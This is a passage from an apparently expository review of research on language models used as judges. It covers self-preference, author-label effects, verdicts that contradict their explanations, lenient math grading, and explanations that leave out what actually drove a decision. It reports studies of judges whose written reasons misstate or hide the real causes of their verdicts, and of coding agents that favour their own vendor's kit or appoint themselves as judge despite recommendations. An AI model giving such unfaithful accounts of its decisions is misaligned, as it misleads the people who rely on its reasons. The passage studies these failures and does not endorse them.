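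If the account is right, asking for reasons could greatly affect the ratings in a task like this. A model that writes its reasons before rating might work out what the author is supposed to believe and rate the statement by how well it fits. Or it might notice that it was asked for its own agreement. We can't tell from the study which is more likely, because every prompt requested an explanation.

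Popov's direct scores show a much smaller effect. On a ten-point scale, work attributed to "Chen" averaged at most 0.05 points lower than work attributed to "Sergey". Gemini 4 Argon's average combined a penalty of 0.35 for "Chen" on the book extract with a bonus of 0.24 on the exam answer. Popov used newer judges, had them rate writing quality, and gave a surname, which is a weaker cue than a stated nationality. Any of these differences could explain the smaller effect, so the comparison is inconclusive.

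### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own output over equally good output from other models. The obvious test is to have a judge compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it wrongly picks its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this test counts confusion as favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it poorly. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and it would do the same if another model had written that answer.

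They correct for this with a substitution. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with the correct one. It then compares a third model's wrong answer with the same correct one. The self-preference is

P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer).

For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they use answers that independent judges rated as worse.

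On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8%. After the correction, its self-preference was 10.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B's figure fell from 35.5% to 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4 picked its own inferior news summaries 49.2% of the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries even more often. Its corrected figure was therefore −17.8 points, which suggests, if anything, a bias against its own summaries.

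Across reproductions of four earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. (The abstract gives this figure for a different quantity, but the introduction and conclusion support this reading.) After accounting for this uncertainty, half of the results were no longer statistically significant, but some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 89.6% may not hold for current judges.

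The same researchers tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference, as an earlier study had reported. Self-preference fell in some cases but rose in the Qwen models and on MMLU overall.

The earlier finding and this one could both be right, because reasoning can improve a judge's accuracy without making it fairer to other models. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, and with reasoning these rates fall to 30% and 20%. The uncorrected measure drops by 20 points, but self-preference, the gap between the two rates, doubles from 5 points to 10.

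#### Removing the style and adding a label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a similar conclusion about unlabelled work using a different method, which removed writing style altogether. Ten models from the past two years each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections on four criteria, using a seven-point scale, and gave two or three sentences of justification.

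Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points below. Most of these differences reflected quality, since nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

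The results were different for Popov's 90 machine-written texts, which kept their style. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favoured texts by their own families, by 0.34 and 0.55 points on the ten-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts down by 0.28. A judge may recognise its family's style, or it may score that style differently without recognising it.

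Chae and colleagues then added labels to selections that a judge had previously rated about equally. A selection labelled as "your own" scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection labelled as the work of "another language model". All ten judges tended to favour work labelled as their own, and the real author made no detectable difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own but didn't change the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

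Popov's judges had no such consistent preference for their own names. The justifications may explain the difference, since Chae's judges wrote them and Popov's did not, but Chae and colleagues also used high levels of native reasoning where the models allowed it. They also told the judge explicitly that the work was its own, whereas Popov's judges had to infer this from a filename containing "Claude". To isolate the effect of the justifications, someone would have to use the same label with and without them.

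The direction of the label effect also depended on the criterion. In a follow-up, the ten models rated 90 research proposals on ten-point scales. The "your own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

This suggests one way in which asking for reasons could reverse a bias. Suppose that a judge's overall score is a weighted average of novelty and feasibility, with weight *w* on feasibility. The effect of the label is then

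0.244 × (1 − *w*) − 0.116 × *w*,

which is positive when *w* is small and negative once *w* exceeds about 0.68. If writing reasons made the judge dwell on practical obstacles, the overall bias could change sign even though the bias on each criterion stayed the same. Nobody has shown that this happens, but separate scores for each criterion would reveal it.

### Grading and choosing

Author labels can affect votes much more than ratings. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles. The three models voted for the best post under each title and also rated the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. False labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by no more than 12%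 of the scale.

A judge picking at random would choose its own post a third of the time. Gemini chose its own 45.3% of the time without labels and 11.3% with correct labels, so the labels reversed its self-preference. Claude chose its own posts in 46.7% of votes without labels, 60% with correct labels and 18.5% when they were labelled "Gemini".

A slight preference can decide a forced choice every time, as in the example of hiring Mary or James, so the gap between votes and ratings doesn't have to mean that the two formats draw on different preferences. Votes are also split among three posts, so one post can gain share only if another loses it. The labels were the names of real products, so the votes may reflect those products' reputations as well as any bias toward "self" or "other". The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from ten titles and have no margins of error.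 Saraf and colleagues do not say whether the judges gave reasons, so it's unclear whether the results come from the direct or the justified format.

The blog post *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that write and edit software for a user. In one experiment, the agents graded 25 pieces of code that the researchers attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code attributed to its own company. Both gave slightly higher grades to code attributed to a human, which agrees with the results for stories and filenames.

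In another experiment, the agents had to add an AI feature to a program and could choose whose software kit to use. (A kit is a ready-made library for calling a company's models.) Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time.

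Claude's preference for Anthropic's kit came largely from Claude Code, the tool it was running in. When the researchers ran the same model directly, it chose Anthropic's kit 22% of the time, and 16% when they recommended OpenAI's. Claude Code had a similar effect when the agents had to appoint a model as the judge in an evaluation. When the researchers recommended a competitor, Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time inside Claude Code, but only 7% outside it.

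In one case, Claude gave a reason in its thinking text, mentioning a set of instructions supplied with Claude Code for working with Anthropic's kit. The runs outside Claude Code make that explanation credible, but they don't show that those instructions were responsible, because they also lacked everything else Claude Code adds to the prompt.

The two companies' kits differ in more than their names, and a programmer could have good reasons to prefer either, so this experiment isn't a matched-pair test. It still shows that a model can grade code evenly and yet choose its own company's products, a preference that an audit of its grades would miss. The researchers report runs outside the vendor's tool only for Claude, so Codex's preference for OpenAI's kit could come from the model, the tool or both.

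## When the written reasons and the score disagree

A judge may list serious faults and still give a high mark, or find nothing wrong and still reject the work. Code and mathematics are useful for studying this because an experimenter can usually check whether the work is correct, and so tell whether the score or the reasons were wrong.

### Asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models check short Python programs against a written description of what each program should do. The more than 700 tasks came from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one with a bug. The models could read the programs but not run them.

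Each judge worked under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a brief explanation after the verdict. The third, the full prompt, asked for the verdict and then, if it was "no", for an explanation and a corrected program.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected. Each cell gives the rates for the bare verdict, the verdict with an explanation, and the full prompt, in that order.

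| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

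Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts, particularly those asking for explanations and corrections, lead to more misjudgements. The table supports this for the full prompt, which raised the rejection rate for correct programs in all 15 combinations of judge and collection. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect, as the rate rose in eight combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o and Llama rejected more correct programs in every collection, while Mistral rejected fewer.

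Even the result for the full prompt is less certain than 15 out of 15 suggests. The paper gives a second set of figures for that prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment, and some differ from the first by ten points or more. In the second set, Gemini rejected 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% of the correct programs, slightly fewer than with the bare verdict. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama appear in both sets and are much larger than the differences between the sets.

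A higher rejection rate could mean that a judge has become harsher, or that it is looking more carefully and sometimes going too far. Its verdicts on buggy programs help distinguish the two. With the bare verdict on MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy programs and wrongly rejected 184 correct ones. With the full prompt, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from about 80% to 56%. GPT-4o therefore became harsher, rejecting 267 more correct programs while catching at most 19 more buggy ones. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain itself, accepting more of both the correct and the buggy programs.

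These results show how much asking for reasons can change how harshly a judge scores in general. They don't measure bias in the matched-pair sense, because a bug should affect the score.

### Faults that were not there

The verdict comes first under all three prompts, so the extra rejections probably come from the instruction, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment. Asking for a fix may suggest that the code needs one, and two of the three steps in the full prompt apply only to faulty code.

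The judges' explanations fit this account fairly well. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main complaint:

- In 48.2%, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.
- In 14.1%, it added a requirement that was not in the description.
- In 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to".
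- In 11.7%, it misread the description.

The judges mostly claimed that working code didn't work, and rarely complained about style or speed. That counts against another explanation, which Jin and Chen raise, that a longer prompt signals a stricter standard of good programming. A judge with a stricter standard should have complained about untidy or slow code.

Jin and Chen used the corrected programs to check such claims, running the original program and the judge's fix on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they changed the verdict to "yes". Under the full prompt, this cut the average rejection rate for correct programs from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Much of this drop was to be expected, because the tests included those supplied with HumanEval and MBPP, which a correct program should pass. A reviewer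 who already had those tests would also have less need for a language model to judge the code.

### Explanations that argue against the verdict

To find contradictions, Jin and Chen gave GPT-4o each verdict with its explanation and asked whether the explanation supported the verdict. They told it not to consider whether the code was correct. It could answer "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear".

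Each judge gave more than 2,800 answers under the two prompts that asked for reasons. Contradictions occurred in about 2% of these answers for GPT-4o, 3% for Llama, and 5% for Gemini and Mistral. The full prompt didn't ask for reasons after a "yes", so the rates among answers that contained reasons would be somewhat higher, but still far below the 34.2% that Gan and colleagues found.

Asking judges for a fix as well as an explanation raised the number of contradictory or unclear explanations on MBPP from 60 to 89 for Claude but lowered it from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

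The direction of the contradictions differed between judges. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the code as correct. In most of Gemini's, Llama's and Mistral's, the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described faults. Claude's were more evenly divided between the two types.

These percentages are easy to misread because a judge that nearly always answers "no" will have most of its contradictions among its "no" answers. The last column of the table below uses each judge's error rates on correct and buggy programs to estimate how often it answered "yes".

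| Judge | Contradictions | Share with a "yes" verdict | Share of all verdicts that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% | 7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 72% | 26% |

GPT-4o's contradictions were split between acceptances and rejections in roughly the same proportion as its verdicts, so there is little sign that its rejections were especially prone to contradiction. More strikingly, Llama accepted only about 215 programs under the two prompts, and about 70 of those answers included an explanation describing faults in the program.

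An explanation can also support a correct verdict but misdescribe the problem. Jin and Chen took buggy programs that the judges had rightly rejected and had GPT-4o compare each explanation with the known bug. The explanations named the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the judge and collection. The symptom figure is not very informative, because the usual symptom is wrong output, which almost any complaint about a program implies.

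The second figure may be too low. In the paper's example of a wrong diagnosis, a program that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12, although it should continue to 0. The judge pointed to that stopping condition and gave the correct condition. But its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the digit-counting logic as missing, while the bug's official type is a wrong value.

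### Marking a student's mathematics

In mathematics grading, a judge can describe an error correctly and then deduct almost nothing for it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems, with marks from expert graders. Four judges then marked the answers using a reference solution that showed how many points each step earned.

The judges gave the same mark as the expert on 26% to 38% of the answers. They were off by two points or more on 26% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) to 49% (DeepSeek-V3.2). When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two people gave the same mark on 82% and never differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply.

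One case involves a sequence with first term *t*. Every later term is one more than three times the sum of all the terms before it:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 3*S*ₙ + 1,

where *S*ₙ is the sum of the first *n* terms. The first part asks which *t* makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student worked out the second and third terms, 3*t* + 1 and 12*t* + 4, and required the three terms to be in proportion:

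*t*(12*t* + 4) = (3*t* + 1)².

The solutions are *t* = 1 and *t* = −1/3. The student rightly rejected *t* = −1/3, which makes the next term zero. With *t* = 1, the sequence starts 1, 4, 16.

That checks only three terms, and a proof has to cover all of them. Subtracting the equation for *a*ₙ from the one for *a*ₙ₊₁ gives *a*ₙ₊₁ − *a*ₙ = 3*a*ₙ, so every term from the third onwards is four times the one before. The student had already found that the second term is four times the first.

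The second part is to find the total *T*ₙ, which equals (1 + 4 + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹) + (1 + 2 + … + *n*). The student left out the first 1 and miscounted the remaining powers of 4.

- Correct: *T*ₙ = (4ⁿ − 1)/3 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2
- Student: *T*ₙ = (4ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/3 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − 1

For *n* = 1 the correct total is 2, and the student's formula gives 0.

The expert gave this answer 5 points out of 14, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 10. Gemini's explanation mentions both errors. Gemini deducted one point of seven for the missing proof and three of seven for the faulty sum. It agreed with the expert about what was wrong with the answer but deducted fewer points for it.

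In another case, Gemini called a student's mistake in simplifying a trigonometric function a "Major Error" but gave 11 points where the expert gave 2. It awarded points for later steps that were reasonable given the mistake. The marking scheme allowed almost no points for those steps because they dealt with the wrong function.

Mao and colleagues picked these examples from Gemini's largest disagreements with the experts, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Gemini was off by at least two points on 64 answers. In a review of those answers, the most common disagreement, with 26 cases, was over how heavily to penalise an error.

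Asking for reasons may not have caused the judges' leniency, and the experiment can't test whether it did because it has no condition in which the judges gave only a mark. The paper describes its method as reasoning before scoring, but the printed prompt puts the score first and the explanation after it. The prompt also tells the judge to give partial credit and to focus on understanding rather than formatting, which could account for some of the leniency.

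When Gemini had to write out a step-by-step check of the student's work before giving a mark, the share of marks that were off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%, so overlooked errors were probably not the main problem. When the prompt instead included two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor, the share fell from 28.7% to 26.0%. These examples should have helped more if Gemini only needed to learn how strict to be. Two examples may be too few to show how many points to deduct for each kind of error.

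### Biased answers and biased explanations

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether socially biased answers come with biased explanations in five small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The test used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering 11 kinds of bias, including age, religion and nationality. Some questions give too little information to answer, so the right choice is "not enough information". Others contain the answer, which may go against a stereotype.

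Each model chose an answer and explained it. Rajwal and colleagues then labeled each answer and each explanation 0 (unbiased) or 1 (biased) and calculated the correlation between the two sets of labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that biased answers and biased explanations always occur together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

All the correlations were below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, they ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. The correlation was statistically significant for 45 of the 55 combinations of model and bias. Seven of the ten exceptions involved religion or sexual orientation, which had the fewest questions. The paper concludes that models with biased decisions don't always have biased thoughts.

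Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are biased and 200 of their explanations are too. If the two were unrelated, about 40 of the biased answers would have a biased explanation. With a correlation of 0.30, about 88 would, and with 0.56, about 130. Even at 0.56, the top of the range, about a third of the biased answers would come with an explanation that seems unbiased.

#### How the study measured biased reasoning

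A larger model, Llama 3 70B, read each question and explanation and labeled the explanation as biased or unbiased. Rajwal and colleagues also tried six automatic methods of detecting biased explanations, including one of their own, BRAIN. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the three options when given the question and its context with those it gives when given the question and only the explanation. If the two sets of probabilities are similar, the explanation agrees with the answer. An explanation counts as biased if it agrees with a biased answer or disagrees with an unbiased one. Measured against Llama 3 70B's labels, BRAIN scored 0.81 out of 1, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.84. These scores can't show whether the labels were right.

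The labels for the answers are cruder. Any wrong answer counts as biased, including one that goes against the stereotype and one that says "not enough information" when the text contains the answer. A model that misread the question would therefore have its answer labelled biased even if its explanation was unbiased. Such cases lower the correlation, as do random mistakes by the labelling model. But if Llama 3 70B tended to label explanations as biased because they supported wrong answers, the correlation would be too high.

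The correlation between bias in the answers and bias in the explanations is also limited when the two are biased at different rates. If 400 of 1,000 answers were biased but only 100 of their explanations were, the correlation could not exceed 0.41, even if every biased explanation came with a biased answer. A correlation below 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the answers and reasons are separate.

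The "thoughts" in the title are mostly justifications, because the prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation second. In a separate experiment, the researchers put an explanation in the prompt before the model answered. Unbiased explanations generally made the answers more accurate and biased ones made them less accurate, as the probability account predicts. But an explanation of a right answer usually reveals the answer, so some of the improvement may come from copying.

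### An auditor for critiques and verdicts

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports a larger check of whether reasons support verdicts. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, read answers to medical and scientific questions. For each answer, they gave a true-or-false verdict on whether it met a given criterion and wrote a short critique. The auditor, a stronger model called GPT-OSS-120B, then read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

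The auditor's rules are stricter for favourable verdicts. A "true" verdict is consistent with its critique only if the critique supports every part of the criterion, while a "false" verdict is consistent if the critique identifies even one part as missing, contradicted or insufficient. A critique that is too vague to support its verdict counts as inconsistent. The measure is the share of judgements that are consistent.

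In seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and model being judged, judgements passed more often when the verdict came before the critique than after it. A judge that writes its critique second can fit it to the existing verdict, as seemed to happen with the relabelled stories. A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence that the reasons produced the verdict, even if they are consistent with it.

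The order also affected severity. Judges that wrote the verdict first were more lenient, passing more of the criteria that an answer met but also more that it didn't. Writing the critique first made them stricter, perhaps because it turned up faults that then counted against the answer.

The auditor also compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. In seven of eight combinations, the ratings were less consistent with their critiques than the verdicts were, even though the auditor's instructions allowed for small differences in how a judge scores partial success. A judge has more ways to depart from its reasons when it gives a number than when it answers yes or no. Judging all the criteria in one call made Qwen2.5-3B much less consistent, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed.

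### Two directions of disagreement

We can think of a mark as the maximum score minus a deduction for each fault, so a judge has to find the faults and decide how many points to deduct for each. In the sequence problem, Gemini found the faults well but deducted 4 points where the expert deducted 9. A poorly applied scale is therefore a natural explanation when a judge gives harsh reasons but a lenient score, and a fixed deduction for each error would be the obvious thing to try.

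A scale can't explain the reverse case, where GPT-4o rejects a program but its explanation identifies no fault to deduct for. Something other than the stated reasons must have produced the rejection. The request for an explanation or a fix may have made "no" more likely before the model had written anything about the code. The model may then have gone through the program to explain its verdict and concluded that the program worked. If so, these contradictions should become rarer when the explanation comes first. Jin and Chen did not test that order.

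A "yes" followed by a list of faults is harder to interpret. The judge may have listed small problems that don't break the requirement, in which case the answer isn't contradictory. If the program was buggy, the judge may have accepted it too quickly and found the bug while explaining. If the program was correct, asking for an explanation may have led the judge to invent a fault after giving the right verdict.

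The distinction also matters for measured bias. Suppose that two copies of the student's solution differ only in the name at the top. If the judge finds the same two faults in both but deducts 4 points from one and 6 from the other, the measured bias is 2 points, even though both justifications list the same faults. If it instead deducts 2 points per fault but finds two faults in one copy and three in the other, the bias is again 2 points, but the extra fault appears in the justification.

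## What a justification shows about how the model judges

Suppose that a judge gives a résumé 6 out of 10 and explains that the candidate has never managed anyone. It is natural to conclude that the judge values management experience. That conclusion depends on three claims:

1. The model gave these reasons, and would give them again for the same résumé.
2. The reasons caused the score.
3. The same causes operate when nobody asks for reasons.

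If all three are true, the justification may reveal part of the model's evaluative stance, a stable tendency to value some things above others.

### One set of reasons out of many

A model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time it gets the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, argues that a single run is therefore poor evidence about whether an explanation is faithful.

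In the earlier example, the judge sometimes wrote "gaps" reasons about résumé A and sometimes "strengths" reasons. Someone who read only one justification would think the judge was either impressed by A or unimpressed. The judge's tendency is how often it gives each kind of reason, which only repeated runs can show.

### Causes that the reasons leave out

In the same example, the reasons do cause the score. But the name on the résumé affects which reasons the judge writes, and the reasons never mention the name. So the second claim can be true of a justification that isn't faithful.

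Researchers look for such omissions by planting a detail that should not matter, then checking whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a prompt can bias a model's answers without the explanations revealing the source of the bias, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

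In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six judges from 2025 or earlier. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of short stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. Below the texts, the prompt added an invented detail about each one, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the details and asked again.

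The table shows the results for two kinds of detail in the story test. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first story when the details swapped places. All the shifts favoured the newer story or the educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: reasons that mention it (%) | Education: shift | Education: reasons that mention it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
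| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Qwen mentioned education in only 13% of its justifications, although the detail often affected its verdicts. Its shift of 74 points means that at least 74 of the 100 verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the authors' education. If Qwen had mentioned education in just one of the two justifications for each of those pairs, the rate would have been at least 37%.

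Judges mentioned the details more often when they compared factual answers, perhaps because a date can be a good reason to distrust an answer. Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, yet the date still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points.

A judge can also mention a detail that has no visible effect on its verdicts. On the factual questions, Qwen mentioned the author's stated ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. This is a net shift, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Even so, counting how often a judge's reasons mention race would be a poor way to measure its racial bias.

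The model was prompted to give its verdict before its reason, so none of these reasons could have caused a verdict. The experiment shows that justifications written after the verdict leave out important causes, but reasons written before it could be different.

#### When the reasons come first

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions but were missing from the reasoning the models wrote beforehand. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decided whom to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. For each task, another model read 30 applications, suggested factors that might influence the decision, and edited the applications to add or remove each factor. The researchers called a factor an unverbalized bias if it consistently shifted decisions in one direction, but the models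 cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where two versions of an application received different decisions. Simply repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing the factor.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing its debt-to-income ratio as too serious to overlook. It approved the other, describing the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

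That last figure is less damning than it looks, because some decisions would have changed for other reasons. The published effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 pairs had different decisions, about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. If those 130 were unrelated to any general preference, and about 130 of the 220 were too, the preference explains only about 90 of the 350. A model that always gave the real cause would cite religion about a quarter of the time, which is about twice Claude's 12.4%.

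The models also cited many factors in their reasons. In hiring, QwQ-32B had an unverbalized preference for candidates who spoke Spanish, while the other six models cited Spanish too often for it to count as unverbalized. The paper tabulates every factor that was an unverbalized bias in at least one model. In 83% of the cases where a tabulated factor was not an unverbalized bias in a given model, that model had cited it too often to qualify. The paper describes these cases as significant effects, but its procedure drops frequently cited factors before the statistical test, so some of them may not have affected the decisions.

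#### Changing the labels and asking again

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a judge's explanation depends on the texts it compares or on their labels. They had a language model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so that neither was clearly better. Five small open models chose between the summaries, one of which was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. After each choice, the researchers swapped the labels and let the judge revise its verdict.

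They compared three ways of asking:

| What the judge had to do | Verdicts revised after the labels changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 76 to 85 |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide and explain | 76 to 82 |
| Write notes on each criterion with quotations, then score from those notes alone | 5 to 22 |

Some of the revisions may have occurred because the judges were asked twice. Measuring that effect would require asking them again with the labels unchanged. In a separate one-round test, swapped labels hardly moved the judges in the first row towards the summary the labels favoured.

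The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same, although it is unclear by how much. The paper reports changes of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, changes that large would mean the two explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible because both are about the same summaries.

Writing notes first seems to have made verdicts much more stable, perhaps because only the notes forced the judge to write its evidence before its verdict. The printed prompt for the second row lists the criteria but still asks for the verdict first. A less likely explanation is that the judges that wrote notes declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, and there may be little reason to revise a tie. The judges in the second row also tied 71% to 84% of the pairs, yet they revised most of their verdicts.

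When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, 48% to 70% of the explanations from that second prompt treated the padding as a merit, compared with 30% to 55% for the plain prompt and 15% to 26% for the notes. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a choice that the padding influenced. The models were small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

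### Arguments for incompatible answers

A model can write convincing arguments for two contradictory answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave models 4,834 pairs of mirrored questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They asked each question separately and told the model to reason before answering yes or no.

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, in one case on the grounds that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When they reversed the question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The justification in one of those runs was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

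The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the rate ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for thinking. Giving Claude a much larger allowance raised its rate to 0.25%, partly because it attempted questions it had previously declined to answer.

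An innocent explanation is that the order of the question affects which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model did cite different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, without otherwise changing its argument. But in about 18%, it used the same facts and changed only the argument, so faulty recall can't explain those. (Both figures are medians for the eight models with the most cases.)

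The low rates may not apply to ratings. A film has one release date, so a model that knows the date can't easily argue both ways. It is easier to argue both ways about a story's style, and the models did so when they praised a passage under one label and then criticised it under another.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Checking a judge model's verdicts doesn't show whether its reasons are sound. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model list five reasons before choosing between two answers. They split human experts' explanations into separate points and measured how many of those points the model also made.

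One task asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer because the first broke the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. The larger model, o3, identified both problems. o3-mini mentioned none of the experts' points and instead praised the second answer's emoji and its heading, which labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters. Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched the experts' reasons almost 50% less often.

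The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts would match each other. Some examples also had up to seven points, which five reasons can't cover.

The training results are better evidence of whether reasons cause verdicts. When the researchers rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, its match with the experts' points fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from them. Training can therefore improve verdicts or reasons separately, even in a judge that writes its reasons first.

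Correct verdicts with poor reasons, which Wang, Liu and colleagues call "deceptive alignment", can arise without deception, because a judge that isn't rewarded for good reasons has no pressure to keep producing them. A judge's reasons can also be faithful without matching human reasons, since it could reach its verdict in an unusual way and describe that accurately.

### Three readings of a reversal

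The third claim, that the same causes operate when the model isn't asked for reasons, is hardest to defend when the bias changes direction. Suppose a judge favours résumé A when it gives only scores and résumé B when it also justifies them. This result has at least three possible interpretations, which lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What else we should find |
|---|---|
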